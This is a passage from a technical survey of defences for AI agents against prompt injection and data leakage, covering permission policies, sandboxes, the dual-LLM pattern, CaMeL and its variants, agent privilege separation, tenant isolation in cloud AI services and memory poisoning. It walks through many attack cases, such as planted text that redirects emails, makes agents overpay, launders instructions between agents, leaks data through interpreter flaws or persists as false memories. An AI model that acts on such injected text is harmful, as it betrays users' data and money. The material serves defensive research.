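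Jing measured the effect of the policy separately from that of the sandbox. Of 117 disguised commands, 115 got through with no protection, 51 with a gate that checked the text of commands, and 36 with the full set of roles. Adding a model of an operating-system sandbox cut this to 9, stopping three-quarters of the commands the policy had missed, including commands that used unusual spellings of file paths. When Jing ran commands in the real sandbox, 5 of the 66 that could test it took effect, a similar rate, but they were not the ones the model had predicted. One of them deleted a file on a different drive, outside the area the sandbox was supposed to protect.

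### Who writes the rules

A deterministic check enforces whatever policy it is given, even a bad one. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises this objection to Progent, noting that people make mistakes when writing policies by hand and that injected text may influence automatic updates. Progent's solver detects updates that widen access, but someone still has to recognise when one is unjustified and refuse it.

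Mistakes are easy to make because permission rules interact. An agent with *n* permissions has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs that might be dangerous together, such as reading customer records and sending email. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's banking policy has 11 permissions and 55 pairs, while an agent with 100 permissions would have 4,950. They wrote a program to check the pairs. In a customer-service policy with only eight permissions, it found two conflicting rules that made one action impossible, though this error would only have been an inconvenience. The program can also find combinations that would let data out, but it can't detect when developers have labelled a source as trusted by mistake. Most of the tool-based attacks that got past AgentCap used arguments that the policy did not check or fields that nobody had labelled.

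Having a model write the policy saves work and tailors the policy to each request, but a request may not determine which permissions the agent needs. "Sort out my travel for Thursday" could mean checking a train time or cancelling a hotel. Zhou and Zhang also point out that a policy can fit a plan exactly when the plan involves more access than the task requires. If an agent plans to send a whole dataset to an outside analysis service, a policy based on that plan will permit the transfer, even if the agent could have done the analysis locally. They propose first giving the agent limited access to explore, then looking for a plan that works within the permissions it already has.

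Developers can't foresee every task when they write the rules. If the system blocks tool calls that the rules don't mention, as Progent does, users can't complete some legitimate tasks. If it allows them, as SEAgent does, attackers can exploit gaps in the rules. The benchmarks probably understate both problems, because real users will ask for things the developers never saw. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao fixed their policies before testing, which is good practice, but they wrote them while looking at the benchmark's user tasks.

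For tools that can send, pay or delete, blocking by default is usually better, because a user can report a blocked task while a stolen file may go unnoticed. Developers can be less strict with tools that only read harmless data. They also need to test the finished system by attempting forbidden actions. Jing found four defects this way and none by reviewing the design. One was a programming error that made the system refuse two kinds of request every time, which had looked like extra strictness.

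### Harm within the permissions

Injected text can still do harm through calls that even a well-written policy has to allow. In the example with Alice's list, Progent eventually allows Slack messages only to Alice but does not restrict their content. An injected line could make the summary false or insert a link to a fraudulent site. AgentCap's sample payment rule checks where the payee came from but does not restrict the amount, so injected text might get the agent to overpay a supplier the user named.

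Developers can close some of these gaps by adding conditions, such as a maximum amount or a match against a purchase order, but other gaps have no obvious rule that would close them. For example, an attacker who runs a hotel might plant text that makes an agent prefer that hotel to equally suitable ones. The user did ask the agent to book a hotel, and every argument in the tool call is valid. Shi and colleagues place such attacks outside Progent's scope, along with attacks that only change what the agent tells its user.

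Permissions work best when harm depends on something software can check, such as a recipient, an amount or a file path. When harm depends on whether the AI system's judgement is sound, the operator has to limit the consequences, for example by allowing only bookings that the user can cancel.

### Tools that change after approval

A policy also depends on a tool still doing what it did when somebody approved it. Many agents use tools that run on a provider's server, and the provider can change them at any time. Zhou and Zhang describe a tool that begins forwarding its data to another company while keeping its name and arguments. Rules based on names and arguments, like those in Progent, would still allow the calls. Ji and colleagues assume that tools come from a trusted source.

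The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend an allowlist of tools and specific versions, which the operator regularly checks. Zhou and Zhang survey a proposal called ETDI, in which providers sign each version of a tool's definition and declare the permissions the tool needs. If the description or the requested permissions change, the operator can suspend the tool until someone reviews it. This catches a provider that adds hostile instructions to the description, which the model reads when choosing which tool to call. Changes to the code behind an unchanged definition can still go undetected, because the signature only shows who published the definition and the code stays on a server the operator can't inspect.

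Where possible, the operator can avoid the problem by running a fixed version of the tool in a sandbox with restricted network access. If a tool exists only as a remote service, the operator should assume the provider can keep everything the agent sends and return any text. Such a tool should have its own narrow credential and receive only the data it needs for each call. The privilege-drop rule also applies to the tool's results, so after reading them the agent should have no more access than the operator would give the provider.

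## Keeping untrusted text away from decisions about actions

Permission rules limit what a hijacked agent can do, but the attacker still chooses among the permitted actions. In an ordinary agent loop, an instruction hidden in a web page becomes part of the input the model uses to choose its next action.

Designers can instead decide an agent's actions before the model reads any untrusted text. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) requires that untrusted input, once an agent has taken it in, be unable to trigger any action that could harm the system or its surroundings. The privilege-drop rule removes a model's access after it has read untrusted text, while the designs below mostly divide the work so that the part that reads such text never has that access.

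### Willison's two models

The idea goes back to April 2023, when Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed using two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, passes material between them. If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the system works like this:

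1. The privileged model asks for the email. The controller fetches it, stores it as $VAR1 and tells the model only that name.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of $VAR1. The controller inserts the text and sends it to the quarantined model.
3. The controller stores the summary as $VAR2.
4. The privileged model tells the controller to display $VAR2 to the user.

The privileged model never receives the email's text, so an instruction to delete the inbox reaches only a model that can't delete anything. The summary must also be hidden from the privileged model, because a hijacked quarantined model could copy the instruction into it. Willison allowed an exception when the quarantined model only has to choose from a fixed set of categories, since the controller can check that the answer is in the set before passing it to the privileged model.

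He called his own solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build and makes the assistant worse to use, and a single programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model would remove its protection.

In a simple example from NCC Group, a security firm that tests AI applications, a shop's assistant can manage a customer's account and place orders. When the customer asks what reviewers think of a product, the assistant calls a summary function, and the shop's software sends the reviews to a second instance of the model with no sensitive functions. The software then adds the summary to the reply. A hostile review can make the summary wrong but cannot trigger a purchase. Both instances can use the same model, since only their tools differ.

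Developers could easily undo this separation when the customer asks another question, because an application normally sends the whole conversation back to the model, including the summary. NCC Group therefore tells developers to replace the summary with a placeholder in the copy that the privileged instance sees. This makes follow-up questions about the reviews more awkward to handle, because the second instance has to answer those too.

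Sometimes the privileged model needs a result from the untrusted side. NCC Group recommends converting it to a type that can't carry instructions, such as a whole number for a suggested quantity. The worst outcome is then a bad suggestion. Ordinary code has to check the type, because an attacker could also fool a model that did the checking.

### CaMeL on one request

In 2025 Google DeepMind published CaMeL, a system by Debenedetti and colleagues that fixes a flaw in Willison's design. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains the flaw with their example. A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and says that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to extract the address. If an attacker has planted an instruction in the notes to return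 a different address, the privileged model will take only the actions the user asked for, but it will send the document to the attacker.

CaMeL handles the request in five steps:

1. A planning model sees the request and the available tools, but not the notes. It writes a short program in a restricted version of Python that finds the notes, extracts the name and address, fetches the document and sends it.
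2. An interpreter, the software that carries out the program, fetches the notes.
3. A second model, without tools, extracts the document's name and Bob's address. The program can require the address to have the form of an email address.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its source and with who may read it. CaMeL's developers call these tags capabilities. The notes are untrusted, so the interpreter also treats the name and address taken from them as untrusted.
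5. Before sending, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. If the user already trusts the address, the email goes out. If not, the interpreter can ask the user or block the email.

The format check in step 3 would reject a paragraph of instructions, but it would accept the attacker's address because the address is valid. The tag catches that address. An attacker might instead change the document's name so that Bob receives the wrong file. The address would then be genuine, and the user would depend on a policy that checks whether Bob may read that file.

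The design also improves privacy. The company hosting the planning model sees only the user's request, and a smaller model on the user's own computer could do the extraction.

Willison called CaMeL the first defence he had seen that claimed strong guarantees, and he liked that it does not add another AI model to catch attacks. But someone has to write and maintain its policies, as with other rules for tool calls, and he worries that users who get constant approval requests will approve everything.

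### What CaMeL costs

CaMeL's planner has to write code for data it has not seen. An ordinary agent can open the notes, find two addresses for Bob and work out which is current, but CaMeL's planner would have to write code for that case in advance. It also needs the format of each tool's output beforehand. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) had to add those formats to the tool descriptions in two benchmarks before CaMeL could complete a reasonable share of the tasks.

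Several teams have published completion rates for CaMeL on AgentDojo tasks without attacks. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, could not fully reproduce CaMeL's results, so they compared its published figure with their own run of an undefended agent. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a run of CaMeL's released code, adapted to the benchmark. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks with its policies on and off.

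| Source | Compared with | Comparison | CaMeL with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhagwatkar and colleagues | No defence | 83.0% | 53.6% |
| *SecureClaw* | Progent, which checks tool calls | 60.8% | 29.9% |
| Garby and colleagues | CaMeL without policies, using GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 37.5% |

All three teams were presenting rival defences, and 16 tasks give only a rough estimate, but each team found large losses.

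The loss has two causes. The planner has to work without seeing untrusted text, and policies block some of the actions it plans. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without policies on a benchmark of professional tasks divided among several agents, so their results mostly show the effect of the first cause. Completion fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest. This loss will probably keep shrinking as models get better at writing programs. In the banking test, switching on the policies prevented almost half of the tasks that had been completed without them, and better models may not help as much there. If a user asks an agent to pay a bill, the account number has to come from the bill, so a policy that forbids payments based on untrusted text will block the task however good the planner is.

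A reviewer who hears that a product uses CaMeL should ask which policies are switched on, because without policies nothing stops an attacker from swapping Bob's address. Garby and colleagues tested 144 combinations of task and attack. In 97 of them, the attacker needed an action that the user's task would never include, so separating the planner from the data was generally enough. In the other 47, the plan already contained a call that the attacker could misuse. With the policies off, these attacks succeeded in 3 of 141 runs against one model and in none against GPT-5.2. With them on, every completed run resisted the attack. An operator might leave the policies off because this gain looks small for a loss of half the usefulness, but the low success rate may reflect the benchmark's attacks more than the danger.

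AgentDojo also distinguishes poorly between good defences. Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested a simple filter, a language model that removes suspicious text from tool results, and recorded no successful attacks on AgentDojo. The case for CaMeL being stronger therefore depends more on its design than on its score.

CaMeL also requires more computation. Its developers report that the median task used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent. The increase can be much larger when an agent operates a desktop computer, because the plan has to cover every screen the agent might encounter. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), output on 17 such tasks rose from about 13,000 tokens to 456,000, though the defended agent had up to five attempts at each task.

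Some of the lost usefulness seems recoverable. Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori, whose planner first practises in an artificial environment, where it can safely read error messages and correct its program. Before the real run begins, the planner can also approve particular uses of untrusted data, such as paying a friend using the details on the friend's website. With GPT-5.2 and enforcement always on, Randori completed 75% of the banking tasks. Across three models, attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 runs. Each approval also gives attackers a possible way in, and both successful attacks relied on an approved use of untrusted data.

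### Six patterns for narrower agents

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that anyone can make a general-purpose agent reliably safe with current models. They ask instead what useful work a deliberately limited agent can do, and describe six patterns for designing one. Two of the patterns correspond to Willison's design and CaMeL.

| Pattern | What it forbids | A task it suits | What an attacker could still do |
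|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | Showing the model the results of its actions | Customer support with a fixed list of actions | Trigger an action on the list through a hostile request |
| Plan-then-execute | Adding or changing steps after reading tool results | Emailing today's schedule to a named person | Change the text of the email |
| Map-reduce | Letting one document affect how the agent treats another | Finding invoices among many files | Get a hostile file counted as an invoice |
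| Dual LLM | Showing untrusted text to the model that has tools | Managing email or bookings | Falsify a summary or an extracted value |
| Code-then-execute | Taking any step outside a program written in advance | Tasks with several dependent steps | Falsify a value the program uses |
| Context minimisation | Keeping the user's request in view while the model writes its answer | Quoting car prices to customers | Influence the search that the request sets off |

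Context minimisation protects against malicious instructions from the person making the request. A customer might ask a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and add an instruction to offer a huge discount. The model turns the request into a database search. The software then deletes the request before the model sees the results and writes the quote.

The differences between patterns matter most when a tool is flexible. Suppose a user asks an assistant to find all tax-related PDFs and move them to one folder. Under plan-then-execute, the assistant might commit to two commands, one that finds files and one that moves them. An injected line in a file could still get it to find confidential documents and move them to a public network drive, because the plan fixed the commands but not their arguments. Under map-reduce, a separate model instance reads each file and answers only yes or no, and ordinary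 software moves the files marked yes. An injection in a file can then only cause that file to be misplaced.

Map-reduce works there because a yes or no is enough. An assistant that drafts replies to email has to produce free text. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that a hijacked drafting model could hide private information in a reply using invisible characters. The user could read the draft carefully and still send the data. The drafting model should therefore receive only information that the recipient is allowed to see.

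### Splitting an email agent in two

Cheng and Tsao (2026), in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, measured what a simpler split achieves in OpenClaw, an open-source platform for agents with many tools. They took their attacks from a Microsoft challenge that drew 461,640 submissions, in which entrants wrote emails meant to make an assistant send unauthorised messages. They kept the successful submissions from the first phase, removed duplicates, and ran the remaining 22,899 against a single OpenClaw agent using GPT-5 mini. They then used the 649 that worked (2.83%) to test three defences.

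One defence split the agent into a reader, which saw the emails and could only store a summary, and an actor, which read the summary and could send email. Another kept a single agent but made it put the emails into a structured message with fields for the sender, subject, summary and action items. The third combined the first two defences.

| Design | Successful attacks | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
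| Single agent | 649 of 649 | 100%, because of how they chose the attacks |
| Single agent with structured messages | 92 of 649 | 14.18% |
| Separate agents | 2 of 649 | 0.31% |
| Separate agents with structured messages | 0 of 649 | 0% |

Separation clearly accounted for most of the reduction in successful attacks, but testing only emails that had already succeeded makes all three defences look more effective than they are. Models vary from run to run, so some of the 649 emails would probably have failed on a second try against the unchanged agent. The entrants had also written their emails to beat a single assistant. Someone who knew about the split would write text designed to survive the summary and change what the actor does, and Cheng and Tsao acknowledge that they did not test this. They also did not test the separated agents on the 22,250 emails that had failed against the single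 agent, a few of which might have worked.

Zero successes in 649 independent attempts would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.46%, at 95% confidence. That limit would be higher if some entries used similar tricks and so were not independent. The difference between two successes and none could easily be due to chance.

Cheng and Tsao call their defence structural, which is true of the reader, because no email can make it use a tool it does not have. But the actor can send email, and it reads the reader's summaries. In the full design, injected content still got into 63.7% of those summaries. The attacks failed because the actor did not act on that content, so this part of the defence depends on the model's behaviour, which was tested with one model and one set of attacks. Under Willison's pattern, the actor would see only a variable name instead of the summary. Cheng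 and Tsao also had a program that looked for suspicious summaries. It only recorded them during the test, but in live use it could block them, which should help against clumsy attacks.

### When one agent instructs another

Larger systems pass text between agents at every hand-over. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that this can defeat CaMeL even when every agent runs it.

In their example, an orchestrator divides up work between a database agent and a notification agent. The user asks for a summary of all job applicants' information to be sent to Julie on Slack. An attacker has planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address as well. Neither the database agent's planner nor the orchestrator's sees this instruction. But the orchestrator then pastes the summary into a message asking the notification agent to send it to Julie. The notification agent treats everything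 in that message as its user's request, so its planner reads the planted instruction and adds a step that emails the applicants' data to the attacker.

Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted text becomes trusted by passing from one agent to another. They proved that in any system where agents call other agents and at least one tool returns untrusted data, some user request will let that data shape an agent's plan, provided the agents can pass results along in the ordinary way. A particular company's users may never make such a request, but reviewers still can't establish that a system is safe by approving its agents one at a time, as was also true of the procurement agent that other agents had come to trust.

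The repair, multi-CaMeL, gives each hand-over two channels. One carries the instruction, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The other carries data under variable names, so the receiving planner can use the data but not read it. Each value keeps the tags that show where it came from.

In tests with 949 attacks on each of five models, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and zero with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that got past the separate CaMeL agents used boundary laundering. With no successes in 949 attacks, the true rate for any one model could still be as high as 0.4%. One of the five, GPT-5.5, resisted every attack with no defence at all, so the test can't show whether multi-CaMeL adds any protection for that model. On the professional tasks, the completion rate was 3.2 percentage points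 lower with multi-CaMeL than with separate CaMeL agents, a modest loss for a system already subject to CaMeL's other drawbacks.

### Planning ahead on websites

A planner can write a program in advance only if it knows what its tools will do. Web agents usually click and type, and the same click can open a product, buy it or delete it, depending on the page. In *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2026) propose giving agents a documented function for each operation on a site, such as searching a catalogue or adding an item to a cart. The agent would then write its whole program before seeing any live page.

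They examined 860 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark built on simulated websites, and judged that a planner could decide the steps of every task in advance. For 81% of the tasks, the program would not need a model while it ran. The rest would need one to interpret text, for instance to decide whether a review was negative. These are people's judgements, and they assume that every site offers a complete set of functions, which real sites often don't. The forum in WebArena has an interface for other programs, but it supports only 33% of the forum's 129 tasks.

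Later in 2026 some of the same researchers built a working version, Baya. Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, filled the gaps in the sites' functions by hand. They then compared Baya with two ordinary agents that choose each step as they go:

| Agent | Tasks completed | Attack success rate | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baya | 77.8% | 0% | 327 seconds |
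| Ordinary agent with browser and site functions | 66.7% | 16.2% | 87 seconds |
| Ordinary agent with browser only | 55.1% | 25.5% | 60 seconds |

Here the more secure design also completed more tasks, the opposite of CaMeL's results on AgentDojo. Preparation probably explains much of this, since Baya's planner had documented functions, guidance for each site and a chance to test its program on made-up data. When a program fails on the live site, the planner needs information about the cause, but an error message might contain an attacker's text, so Baya returns only restricted diagnostic information.

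Somebody has to prepare each site and repeat the work when the site changes. A model could write the functions, but Piet and colleagues warn against letting it learn from live pages without checking the result. An attacker might post a review that gets the model to write a function that reads reviews but also sends data to the attacker, and every later task that used the function would leak data. Piet and colleagues want people to write the functions or developers to validate them before use.

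An agent can also keep looking at pages if software hides the untrusted text. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) describes a system that replaces comments, reviews and other outside text with labelled placeholders before the agent sees the page. The agent can still respond to the layout and choose its steps as it goes. On the one site where Chow and colleagues tested the system, no attack succeeded and it completed 75.3% of tasks, but it took 469 seconds on average and completed fewer tasks than Baya did there. If the software mistakes a stranger's comment for part of the site, the agent will still see the comment.

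### False facts in a sound plan

An agent that follows a fixed plan can still act on false information. Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a watch from a well-known brand, and a seller plants text that makes the extracting model report a cheap copy as genuine. The agent follows its plan to search, compare and buy, and the user gets the copy. Chow and colleagues exclude such attacks from Baya's scope.

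The harm depends on what the program does with the false value. One wrong sentence in a summary of reviews may hardly matter. But if a program approves changes to a company's software whenever a model's output labels them valid, an attacker who manipulates that output can get malicious code accepted. A reviewer should trace each extracted value to the actions that use it and consider what would happen if an attacker had chosen that value.

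Both of Randori's failures came from one such case. The user asked it to read a text file and make the payment described there, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. Randori took the details from the file the user had named. CaMeL's developers encountered the same case and also placed it outside their threat model. Tracking where a value came from can't help when the user has asked the agent to trust that source. Checking the value against a second source can help. For example, the software could compare the account number with the one the company already holds for that supplier.

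### Requests that leave the actions to a stranger

Some requests can't have a fixed plan because the steps depend on text the planner hasn't read. Without reading Alice's to-do list, a planner could write a program to copy it into a calendar, but not one to do the tasks on it. Piet and colleagues found no WebArena tasks that required an agent to take its instructions from such text. This is weak evidence about how often people make such requests at work, since benchmark designers tend to write self-contained tasks.

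A planner may try to satisfy such a request anyway and defeat the protection. Garby and colleagues asked CaMeL, with its policies off, to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planner wrote a program with a branch for each tool, so the text in the file could determine which tool ran. Two attacks succeeded this way. The planner had fixed the program in advance, as the design requires, but the program included nearly every action an attacker could ask for. Reviewers should therefore check both when the planner wrote the plan and how many consequential actions it contains.

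When a task depends on untrusted text, designers can let that text choose from a short list of harmless actions. For more serious actions, NCC Group suggests a separate stage that requires fresh input from the user and receives nothing from earlier stages. A malicious product review might then move a shopping assistant to the purchase stage, but it could not fill in the order.

### When the planner is not safe either

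Isolation reviewers treat the model as hostile, but the design of CaMeL and similar systems exempts the planner, on the grounds that it reads only trusted text. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) objects that the user's prompt may not be trustworthy. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, an employee pasted a stranger's instructions into Claude Code. With CaMeL, the same mistake would let the attacker dictate the planner's program, leaving only the policies to stop the attack.

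The interpreter would then have to track data correctly in hostile code, and Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's does not always do so. Suppose a program emails an outsider only if the user's bank balance is above some amount. The interpreter blocks this because the email would reveal something about the balance. But a program can set a variable to "rich" and then change it to "not rich" only if the balance is low. When the balance is high, the variable does not change, so the interpreter adds no tag and still treats it as public. The program can then send an email that depends on it. CaMeL also reruns failed programs from outside the interpreter, and whether the policy blocks each run can reveal one more bit of a secret.

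Garby and colleagues wrote their own interpreter and gave a computer-checked proof that rules out this class of tracking error. These leaks matter mainly when an attacker can influence the planner, because it is otherwise unlikely to write such programs.

*An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes GAAP, a system that works without a trusted planner. GAAP keeps items such as the user's passport number in a private store and tracks where the agent sends them. The first time a tool call would disclose an item to a particular recipient, GAAP prompts the user for permission and saves the answer for later tasks. It also logs what each outside service has received. Suppose the agent checks the user in for a flight and later tries to email the airline's confirmation to a friend. Because the airline received the passport number at check-in,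 GAAP treats the confirmation as possibly containing it and checks whether the friend is allowed to receive the number.

Because GAAP works even when the planner can't be trusted, the agent can look at results and change its plan. In the developers' tests, it blocked every attempt to disclose private data and lowered task completion by no more than 10%. The protection depends on sensible answers from the user and on accurate descriptions of who receives the data in each tool call. It covers only disclosure, so a hijacked agent could still cancel the flight. Stanley and colleagues suggest combining GAAP with a system such as CaMeL, which would also protect the choice of actions as long as the planner's instructions came from someone the user could trust.

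## Separating customers' data and stored memory

Tracking data through one task does not help if an attacker's text outlasts the task. A service may store the text where another customer's session will retrieve it, or an agent may save it in its notes and read it again a month later.

### How one customer's text reaches another

Wiz's online-shop assistant answers questions using customers' purchase histories. It might also use an index, a searchable store of documents that the model consults while answering. Suppose the shop lets customers add product tips to that index:

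1. An attacker submits a tip about a popular memory card, with an instruction to the model hidden in it.
2. The shop's software adds the tip to the index that all customers share.
3. Another customer asks which camera fits the memory card they bought last year. The search returns the tip because it is about the same card.
4. The model reads the tip alongside that customer's purchase history. If it follows the instruction, it might recommend a fraudulent site, or put the purchase history into a link that leads to the attacker.

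The attacker doesn't need access to the victim's account. If the shop also keeps customers' own documents in the index, the attacker can ask a question that matches someone else's document. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025) describes queries written to closely match another customer's data in a vector database, which finds documents by similarity of meaning.

A shared store of past conversations creates the same problem if the model can search it, because it contains everything customers type. The shop can also mix customers' data by fine-tuning one model, or training it further, on everyone's conversations. The model may then repeat one customer's details to another, and an attacker can submit conversations that bias it towards the attacker's products. Wiz warns that filters may not stop a model from revealing secrets in its training data.

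Caches can leak data without any prompt injection. Services that run models often save the calculations for the opening of a prompt and reuse them when another request begins the same way. *Systematization of Knowledge* cites research showing that this reuse can leak prompts between customers. An attacker who can detect the reuse learns that somebody else sent the same opening text. Giving each customer a separate cache prevents this, but the service then has to repeat some calculations.

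### Which components customers can share

Under Wiz's criteria, customers can generally share a component if it holds none of their data and they cannot change it:

| Component | When customers can share it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation model, the general model the service is built on | Always | Answering prompts does not change it, and it holds no customer's private data |
| Model tuned only on the company's data | Always | The same, provided the company kept its own secrets out of the training data |
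| Model tuned on a customer's data | Never | It may reveal that data, and hostile training files could bias it or attack the training software |
| Index | If it holds no customer data and customers cannot influence it | Otherwise it can leak data or carry injected text |
| Configuration and conversation history | If the model cannot interact with the store, and the database has row-level security | Ordinary software then controls every request |

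The rule for indexes doesn't suit product reviews, which are useful because other customers read them. The shop could instead keep reviews in their own index and have a separate model instance summarise them, as in NCC Group's design.

Row-level security is a database feature that returns only the rows that the person making the request may see. When a customer opens their chat history, the shop's software takes their identity from the login and runs a query that a developer wrote in advance. The customer cannot change the query, so an attacker has very few ways to reach other customers' data.

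An attacker has many more options if the model can write its own queries. Injected text could make it search for a table that the developers forgot to protect, or try to exploit a flaw in the database software. If the model also supplies the customer number, injected text could make it supply another customer's. Row-level security tied to the login still helps, but one mistake could expose every customer's data. Wiz therefore recommends a separate data store for each customer when the model can interact with the store directly.

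Mem0, an open-source memory system, keeps all users' memories in the same physical storage and filters each search by user, according to *Isolated but Exposed* (2026). This works only if every search applies the filter. *Structured Belief State and the First Precision-Aware Benchmark for LLM Memory Retrieval* (2026) found that another product, AgentMemory, failed to keep users' memories apart. A later bug report identified a search route that left out the filter for individual agents. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports a similar gap in MemClaw, a commercial service, where fetching a record by its ID bypassed a limit that applied within a customer's account. That gap has since been fixed. Reviewers should therefore test every way of reaching a record, including searches, direct requests and exports.

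### Shared, single-tenant and mixed designs

| Design | Protection | Cost | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared: one model and shared storage, with a separate index for each customer | Depends on access rules; one missing rule may expose many customers | Lowest | One main system to update |
| Single-tenant: each customer has their own index, storage and machine | Strongest; a break-in at one copy should expose one customer | Highest | Every copy needs updates and monitoring |
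| Mixed: some customers or components get separate copies | Varies by customer | In between | Staff must maintain several arrangements and track who has which |

Wiz recommends reserving single-tenant designs for the most sensitive data and for services that run customers' code. Even in those designs, customers can share the foundation model. A shop with a million customers would gain little from giving each one a separate machine, because its software can look up each person's purchases. A service that analyses confidential documents for 30 law firms has a much stronger reason to give each firm a separate copy.

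Wiz points out that a cloud provider may run "dedicated" indexes in containers on one virtual machine, so they may be less separate than the name suggests. Customer data is also stored outside the index, and AWS's *Multi-tenant Security* lists uploaded files and the database that records who owns what. A company that gives each law firm its own index but keeps all the original documents in one folder has separated very little. Wiz says a company with a mixed design should be open with customers about how well it isolates each of them.

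### What Wiz found in shared cloud services

Wiz tested these boundaries at three large providers. Each attack began with code or queries that an ordinary customer could submit, and none used prompt injection. But an attacker who uses prompt injection to hijack a code-running agent may start with the same access.

Hugging Face hosts AI models and applications for other developers. In April 2024, Wiz reported that it had uploaded a malicious model, broken out of the container that ran it, and gained access that could have exposed other customers' private models. Models in that file format could run code when the service loaded them. Wiz also found that it could read and overwrite other customers' application images in a shared registry. Hugging Face said it had resolved all the issues related to the exploit and had significantly segmented the areas where models run. It continued to accept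 the risky file format, with scans and warnings, because many developers still used it.

SAP AI Core is a service for training and running AI models. Wiz's *SAPwned*, published in July 2024, describes how researchers got past the service's network restrictions and found internal services that required no password. They could reach customers' code, training data and credentials for accounts with other cloud providers. Wiz reported the flaws on 25 January 2024. SAP fixed the first one in February, but Wiz found a way around the fix within two weeks, and SAP finished the repairs on 15 May. Wiz says the attack compromised no customer data. It also thinks better protection of the internal services could have reduced a complete takeover to a minor incident.

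The most serious case was in Azure Cosmos DB, the Microsoft database service where Wiz had found the ChaosDB flaw in 2021. Wiz's *CosmosEscape* (July 2026) describes a flaw that let a customer run code on the gateway, the shared service that carries out customers' queries. Each account had its own primary key, which gave full access to its data. But the gateway could use a single signing key to retrieve the primary key of any customer's account in any region. An attacker with the signing key could have read and changed every database in the service, including Microsoft's own.

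Network isolation didn't protect private accounts either, because the gateway also enforced it. If a company had given each customer a separate Cosmos DB account, the boundaries between those accounts would all have depended on one key.

Microsoft blocked the entry point within 48 hours of Wiz's report in November 2025. It finished a longer-term fix, which included removing the signing key, in July 2026. Its review of access logs found no unauthorised activity apart from the researchers' tests.

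If a vendor says each customer has a separate key, reviewers should ask which systems can issue or retrieve those keys. Wiz recommends keeping privileged credentials outside the boundary around anything a customer can run. A company that rents its database usually can't inspect the provider's design, but it can encrypt its most sensitive fields with a key that the provider never holds. An attacker with the signing key could then have deleted those fields but not read them. But the database can't search encrypted fields in the usual way.

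### Injections that return in later sessions

Many agents save information for later sessions. Anthropic lists several places where an injection could persist: a product's memory feature, the CLAUDE.md files that hold a project's instructions for Claude, shared work folders, and the saved state of scheduled agents. The agent reloads the injected text each time it starts. Separating customers' data does not prevent this, because the text is in the victim's own storage.

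*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that falsely says the user prefers to have invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent that saves the preference may leak every later invoice, long after the email has left its context. All five memory systems tested in the paper were susceptible.

Stored text can cause harm without looking like an attack. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a supplier document containing payment details that are valid only until 30 June. The agent saves the details without the date, and in July it pays an obsolete account. Across 310 test cases and 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model, malicious content persisted in memory 84.2% of the time and caused the intended harm in 50.3% of all cases. The later tasks included cues likely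 to make the agent recall the stored content, so the harm rate in everyday use may be lower.

*Hidden in Memory* (2026) found that attacks using planted memories succeeded more often when the later request was related to the memory. Attackers got false memories saved in 24 of 25 trials on both ChatGPT and Claude. In a separate test of complete attacks on agents' actions, success rates across models ranged from 3% to 66% for related requests and from 0% to 5% for unrelated ones.

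Giving each user and each type of task a separate memory keeps a note saved during web research from affecting the accounts department's payments. But a false note about an invoice would do most of its harm in later invoice work, where the agent would still load it. Dividing memory more narrowly, such as by supplier, would stop one supplier's email from affecting payments to another. Project instruction files rarely need to change during a task, so operators can also make them read-only for the agent.

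### Labelling where memories came from

A provenance label records the source of a memory, such as the user or a particular email. *Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) tested whether showing these labels to the model is enough, or whether software has to enforce them. Six models each worked through 60 simulated office sessions containing 150 planted items in total across five runs. Some items were instructions to copy material to an outsider, and others were false details such as a new bank account.

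With enforcement, an untrusted memory could not start an action. If a payment depended on an untrusted account number, the software showed the user the number and its source and asked for approval. It then treated approved details as the user's own.

| Model | Attack success, no defence | Labels shown | Labels enforced | Legitimate requests completed without involving the user, labels shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
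| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% | 75% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% | 82% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% | 70% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% | 75% |

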